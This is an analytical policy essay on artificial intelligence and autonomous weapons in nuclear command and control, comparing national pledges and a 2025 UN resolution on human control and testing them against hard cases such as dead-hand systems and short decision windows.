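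Laird expected Russia to respond in much this way. He thought it would depend more on nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, which cost less than competing in every area, and would not try to match American autonomous weapons. He also expected Moscow to see those weapons as a threat to its nuclear forces, for example if NATO sent drone swarms against air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad.

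Horowitz replies that this is not new to military planners, because countries already allow for conventional defeat in their nuclear war plans, often under severe time pressure. He adds that even a rapid defeat would not by itself stop a country from retaliating against a nuclear attack. This is convincing for a country whose nuclear forces are safe and separate from the fighting, but less so, as Horowitz acknowledges, for one whose nuclear and conventional forces share command systems. Someone must also decide when to carry out the plan. Leaders can debate this if defeat takes weeks, but if it takes an afternoon, they may have to rely on orders they gave in advance.

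A RAND study of deterrence for the Air Force found that individual technologies usually enable deterrence failures rather than cause them, which is another reason not to blame speed alone. It found that the risk is greatest when several technologies together worsen the older causes of failure. Autonomous weapons would fit this pattern if they made an already desperate government lose faster while understanding less of what was happening.

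#### Whether cheap autonomy widens or narrows the gap

If autonomy made weaker nuclear states stronger, they would face less pressure. Horowitz and colleagues think it could, because commercial companies drive much of the technology and it spreads more easily than stealth aircraft or jet engines. A country that can defend itself with cheap drones has less need to threaten nuclear war. In the model, conventional defeat would do it less harm, and its threshold for striking first rises.

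The war in Ukraine supports the first part of this argument. Outgunned in armour and aircraft, Ukraine turned to inexpensive drones, which by one estimate account for about 70 per cent of Russian casualties, according to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). But here the drones helped a weaker state without nuclear weapons hold off a nuclear power, which makes conventional defeat more likely for that power. Russia has not responded with nuclear weapons, but it has not faced a complete collapse either.

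The United States is worried about the same trend. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026, he said that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it". In his memo, he argued that cheap, precise, mass-produced weapons now threaten the expensive aircraft, ships and vehicles the American military has long relied on, according to Military Times' *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (2026). If the world's strongest military thinks its lead is shrinking, the levelling argument deserves to be taken seriously.

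The new command is also an attempt to restore that lead. Under a 30 November memo obtained by Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*), the military's scattered drone efforts would come under a single four-star headquarters, which would begin operating by 1 October 2027. Its approved mission emphasises cheap, scalable uncrewed forces and "winning the cost exchange", which concerns numbers more than the speed of machine decisions. The command may not take this form, because although the president could establish it under existing law, the budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants may need new legislation, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

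Cheap weapons favour the poorer side only until the richer side builds them too. A country that can afford both stealth bombers and a million drones may increase its lead, at least over opponents who cannot build drones at the same rate. China probably can, so an American build-up would do less to make it fear a quick conventional defeat. Russia has more reason to fear one, because it has a smaller economy and already depends more heavily on its nuclear weapons. Pakistan would face a similar problem if India built such forces first.

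## What a promise of human control covers

Governments can resist the pressure for speed by promising to leave nuclear decisions to people. All five nuclear powers recognised by the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) have now made such a public statement. The statements cover different steps in these decisions, so some would allow a government to hand more to software than others.

American policy covers the most steps. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. "Informing" covers the warnings and advice the president receives before deciding, and "executing" covers sending and carrying out the order. The Trump administration repeated most of this promise in a report to the 2026 NPT review conference, quoted in *Asserting Human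 Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026).

In 2022 Britain and France joined the United States in a paper that promised "human control and involvement" for the same range of actions. In 2023 the State Department put similar wording into a draft declaration on military AI for other governments to endorse, but the current version leaves that wording out.

In 2024, Congress passed a narrower law under which the use of AI must not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision. The law does not cover warnings or advice. It should outlast the broader policy, though, because a president can rewrite a posture review but cannot repeal a law.

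China's pledge dates from 16 November 2024, when Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and it covers only that decision.

In May 2026, Russia wrote in its own report to the NPT conference that "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" in the nuclear field, under strict oversight by the country's highest leaders. The statement describes what Russia says it already does but does not name any step that a person must take.

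None of Kimball's examples come from India, Israel, Pakistan or North Korea. Pakistan has said that it has not delegated launch authority to its officers, but that assurance does not cover machines. North Korea's 2022 law on automatic strikes is evidence against a commitment to human control.

### The vote at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a non-binding resolution proposed by Mexico, demands "human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. It also urges the nuclear powers to publish policies confirming that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions.

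No nuclear-armed state voted for the resolution. *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, reports that France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States voted against it, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. At the earlier committee vote, Argentina and Burundi were the only other states to vote against it, according to Bjertén and Varella (2025) in *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*.

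Russia argued that the nuclear powers should discuss the matter among themselves first. The United States, Britain and France objected that the resolution ignored the potential benefits of AI for nuclear command, and China's reasoning was similar. Their objection had some merit, because the only benefits of AI that the resolution mentions concern disarmament. Pakistan complained that the resolution overlooked risks outside nuclear command and differences in how states run their systems.

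Governments that had already accepted the principle of human control rejected the resolution, which asks for more than most of them had promised. It covers the whole command system, including communications. The American message system already delivers launch orders automatically once a person has activated it, and lawyers could argue over whether that counts as human control of the system.

The United States also objects to making such rules at the UN. It voted against a separate resolution on military AI, which passed by 167 votes to 5. According to Bjertén and Varella, its delegates had warned in committee that the resolution risked leading to a "global governance regime".

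The NPT review conference ended in May 2026 without an agreed document, for the third time in a row. The immediate cause was apparently a dispute over references to Iran's nuclear programme, according to the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026). Negotiators had by then dropped a passage on AI in nuclear command. Russia alone had opposed the passage in earlier drafts, according to InDepthNews (2026). Russia was therefore willing to describe its own practice but not to accept a common text. One possible reason is that other governments could have used such a text to ask how Perimeter, Russia's semi-automatic retaliation system, complied.

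Talks among the nuclear powers have produced little more. Officials from the five NPT powers met in New York in October 2026, but none of their governments has described the outcome, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Russian news site Pravda.Ru, citing the South China Morning Post, reported in *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI* that the three countries were seeking an agreement on human control. In the declaration they released, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), they promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" but did not mention AI.

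The leaders set no timetable for that dialogue, and Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). In a small sign of movement, Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it joins arms control, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

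### What AI does in nuclear forces now

In June 2026 the analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp told War on the Rocks that AI in nuclear operations was "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. It was more interested in using AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Some nuclear work continued, such as using AI to protect command networks from cyber attack.

STRATCOM's commander, Richard Correll, was referring to the analysis of large streams of data when he told Congress in March that AI and machine learning were "now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission". His statement gives a different impression from the earlier one, but both can be true if AI is spreading through the analysis that surrounds nuclear command while launch procedures stay as they were.

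That analysis matters because it informs the president. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* lists intelligence, cyber operations, targeting and decision support among the areas AI is already entering, though it doesn't identify specific systems. According to Agahi's *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026), early warning already uses semi-automated technology to detect and track missiles.

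Correll's predecessor said in 2024 that AI could allow "more effective integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities". Such integration would entangle the two further, and Kimball warns that a mistake in configuring software meant mainly for conventional forces might also affect nuclear ones.

Much less is known about other countries, and the basic terms differ. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) found that in China "nuclear command, control and communications" refers mainly to the software and applications of technical control systems. The American term also covers the infrastructure for warning, planning and decision-making. If both governments promised to keep people in control of nuclear command, control and communications, their promises could cover different things.

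### Testing the wording on hard cases

#### Four minutes and one recommendation

Suppose a submarine has fired a missile at the United States. The president has about four minutes to decide, by the timings given earlier. A computer displays a single recommended strike, and the president approves it.

This satisfies the US-China statement, because a human made the decision. It also satisfies the American law as long as people carry out the order. The broader policy of the United States, Britain and France requires a person to take part in informing the president, but an officer who read the recommendation and passed it on might be enough. Russia's wording could be the strictest, since a leader with no time to consider anything else is hardly exercising "decisive" judgment, but only Russia could confirm that it interprets the wording that way.

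Having people inform the decision also takes time. In the earlier example, conferences and briefings used seven of the fifteen minutes. If software replaced them, the president would have eleven minutes instead of four, but nobody would have checked what was on the screen. The US-China statement permits either arrangement. None of the pledges sets a minimum time for the decision or requires more than one option.

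#### An officer who confirms an alert

An alert is not a decision to use nuclear weapons, so the US-China statement would let a government automate alerts completely. Neither China's pledge nor the American law covers the job Stanislav Petrov did.

The broader American, British and French policy would keep an officer like Petrov at his post, because an alert informs the leader's decision. It would not ensure that he could judge an alert to be false, as Petrov did. An officer who confirmed every alert within thirty seconds because a checklist required it would still count as a human in the loop.

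#### A dead hand with a person at the end

In the best-supported account of Perimeter, duty officers in a bunker would have sent the launch order after the leadership was dead. This arrangement passes most of the tests because the officers are human and have to act before anything is launched, as the American law would require of a similar system.

The US-China statement might even allow a version without the officers. A government could argue that the leader made the decision when he switched the system on, and that the machine only carried it out. The American law would not allow such a system, because nobody would take a "positive human action" at the moment of execution. So although the American text looks narrower, it rules out a fully automatic launch more firmly.

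Russia's report refers to strict oversight by the highest leadership, which is hard to apply to a dead hand system because such a system is meant to work when those leaders are dead.

The UN resolution's general demand covers all nuclear command systems, but its passage against machines that start nuclear decisions by themselves concerns systems that "integrate artificial intelligence". RSIS defines AI as systems trained on data, as opposed to systems that follow written rules. By that definition, Perimeter's sensors and timer would not be AI, so the passage would not cover them.

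| Text | Leader approves a single recommendation | Officer confirms an alert | Dead hand with an officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-China statement, 2024 | Allowed | Does not apply | Allowed, perhaps even without the officer |
| American, British and French policy | Allowed if a person helped to inform the leader | Requires a person but sets no standard | Allowed |
| American law, 2024 | Allowed if people execute the order | Does not apply | Allowed if the officer has to act |
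| Russian report, 2026 | Unclear; judgment has to be "decisive" | Unclear | Unclear once the leaders are dead |
| UN resolution, 2025 (not binding) | Allowed under human "oversight", which it leaves undefined | Requires oversight | Probably allowed |

#### A drone that hits a nuclear radar

Suppose an autonomous drone carrying a conventional explosive destroys a radar that the country under attack also uses to detect nuclear missiles. None of these texts restricts the attacker, because it has not used a nuclear weapon or automated its own nuclear command. The pledges apply only to the victim's response. If the victim keeps its promise, a person will decide whether to respond with nuclear weapons, but without a radar that could have shown whether a nuclear attack was coming.

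Rules for autonomous weapons could fill only part of this gap. Governments meeting in Geneva agreed in November 2026 to start developing such rules, The Science Diplomat reported, though they left open whether the rules would be legally binding. A requirement for human judgment over targets could stop a drone from mistaking a nuclear command vehicle for an ordinary one, but it would not have protected the Russian radar at Armavir, because people chose that target.

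### What the proposals would change

#### Defining control so that someone can test it

Su and colleagues found broad agreement that humans should keep control of nuclear decisions, but none on which actions that covers or what "human control" means. Some governments may mean that a person has to approve each action, and others that a person supervises and can intervene. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that security agreements have to turn the principle into operational safeguards.

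A useful definition of human control would set a standard for how often an officer who confirms alerts catches false ones. A government could require warning crews to reject at least 95 per cent of the false alarms that trainers secretly insert into exercises. If a crew rejected 59 in a row, its superiors could be 95 per cent confident that it met the standard, at least for the kinds of faults the trainers had thought of. For a leader, the definition could require that he receive at least two options and a plain account of which sensors had detected the attack. These rules would strengthen the existing pledges, which a purely ceremonial check can satisfy.

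Governments avoid defining human control, perhaps because opponents can learn how the system works from a precise rule, and a government that has published one can be caught breaking it.

#### Keeping warning software away from the launch order

Kimball wants AI that supports early warning to stay physically disconnected from launch authority. This separation would stop a software fault from causing a launch without any human action. It would also preserve the main benefit of better software, fewer false alarms, which a complete ban on AI in early warning would give up. It therefore answers part of the objection that the United States, Britain and France made at the UN.

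However, disconnecting the computer from the missiles does not help a president who has four minutes to decide, because an officer can still pass the computer's false warning on to the president.

Kimball's other limit would help more in that case. He would bar AI from choosing nuclear targets, including during "adaptive targeting", when planners revise strike options in the middle of a war. The president would then choose among options that people had prepared, as now. But prepared options may fit an unexpected attack badly, and planners may need hours to write a new one.

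#### Fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review is a comprehensive, independent and periodic check of how well a state protects its nuclear systems against accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear state to conduct one that takes AI into account. Earlier reviews could assume that equipment behaves largely as its designers intended and that engineers can test it adequately. Neither assumption is safe for software that learns from data. The people who build advanced AI models also generally do not understand nuclear operations.

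Such a review could find the kind of fault that put a training tape into a live warning system in 1979. It could also establish where AI is already part of the process. That seems the most urgent task if AI is being introduced through intelligence and planning offices that nobody thinks of as nuclear. A government can conduct the review alone and in secret, without waiting for a treaty.

Because of the secrecy, a review may make a system safer without reassuring any rival. Reviewers who work for the government may also hesitate to recommend against putting an expensive new system into service.

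#### Talking during an incident

In the case of the damaged radar, communication would probably help more than any rule about human control. Horowitz's proposed Autonomous Incidents Agreement would at least give an attacker whose drone hit the wrong target an agreed way to explain what had happened. The victim would know the explanation might be false, but would find it easier to believe the strike was a mistake if the attacker promptly sent technical details than if it said nothing.

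The United States and Russia have nuclear risk reduction centres that work around the clock. On 11 September 2001, US officials used theirs to reassure the Kremlin that American defensive measures were not aimed at Russia, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*. The paper suggests that China, which has no such centre, set one up, and that all three countries notify one another before they launch certain missiles or space rockets.

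Advance notice of launches would also reduce false alarms without any change to the software, because a warning crew that expects a test at a certain hour is less likely to mistake it for an attack. China has agreed to notify Russia but not the United States, although it voluntarily warned Washington before missile tests over the Pacific in 2024 and 2026. This makes notification one of the easier steps to imagine after Shenzhen.

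#### More time to decide

The *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (2026) goes further and calls on states to extend decision time and move away from launch on warning. Nobel laureates and other experts issued it after a conference in July (Clarke, 2026, *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*).

Ruling out an American nuclear response until warheads had landed would do the most to help a president who has four minutes to decide. The president would not have to approve or reject anything in that time, and a false alarm would become clear when nothing exploded. Officers could spend hours questioning the computer's recommendation. The United States might lose many of its silo missiles in a real attack, but its submarines could still retaliate.

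This policy would be riskier for Pakistan than for the United States, because Pakistan has fewer ways to protect its weapons and leaders from a nearby opponent. Even the United States would still be able to launch early after declaring such a policy, and a frightened president could reverse it. Governments could make the policy harder to reverse, for example by storing warheads away from missiles. But in a crisis, each side would then have a reason to put its warheads back before the other did, and the first to finish would appear to be preparing an attack.

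### Whether anyone could check

The main objection to any agreement on human control is that nobody could verify it. Governments could use their own satellites to check the freeze Kimball proposes on long-range missile launchers and bombers, but a satellite image cannot show whether a computer has authority to launch a missile. By his count, the United States and Russia each have fewer than 800 of these launchers and bombers, and China has about 550, including empty silos.

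Inspection would not help much either, because a government would not want to show a rival its software and could change it afterwards. The same problems would make it hard to prove that an automated threat was real. A new missile silo takes months or years to build, which gives rivals time to react, but an operator could switch a system from manual to automatic in seconds, probably during the crisis in which the promise mattered most.

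Kimball proposes that the nuclear states report regularly to a standing group of government experts on how they use AI in nuclear command. These reports could expose contradictions and would give officials practice in discussing the subject, but they would still depend on each government's honesty.

The best reply is that a state can benefit from keeping its promise even if its rival does not. Most arms control agreements need verification because cheating brings an advantage. If one side secretly builds 500 extra missiles, the other is worse off for having kept to the limit. Automating a launch is different, at least for a country with submarines at sea. Its rival's automation does not stop those submarines from retaliating, and automating its own response would not make the rival's system any safer. If each system would launch by mistake once in 1,000 years on average, and the two fail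 independently, adding the second would double the risk to about one mistaken launch every 500 years.

This would explain why the United States could pass its 2024 law without asking Russia or China for anything in return. It also suggests that the US-China statement was easy to agree on because neither government thought it was giving up something it wanted.

A government whose opponent analyses a crisis in one minute may well feel that seven minutes is too long, and Su and colleagues warn that fear of falling behind may push states towards more automation. This pressure is more likely to strain the British, French and American promise to keep people involved in informing decisions, which includes warning and advice, than the promise to keep a person in charge of the launch.

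It is also weaker for a state that doubts it could retaliate, because such a state might gain real deterrence from an automatic response. Self-interest alone may not stop it from automating. Its rivals could reduce the temptation by not attacking its nuclear radars and command posts, but a promise not to attack them is also hard to verify, and Ukraine, which attacked Russia's radars, had never made one.
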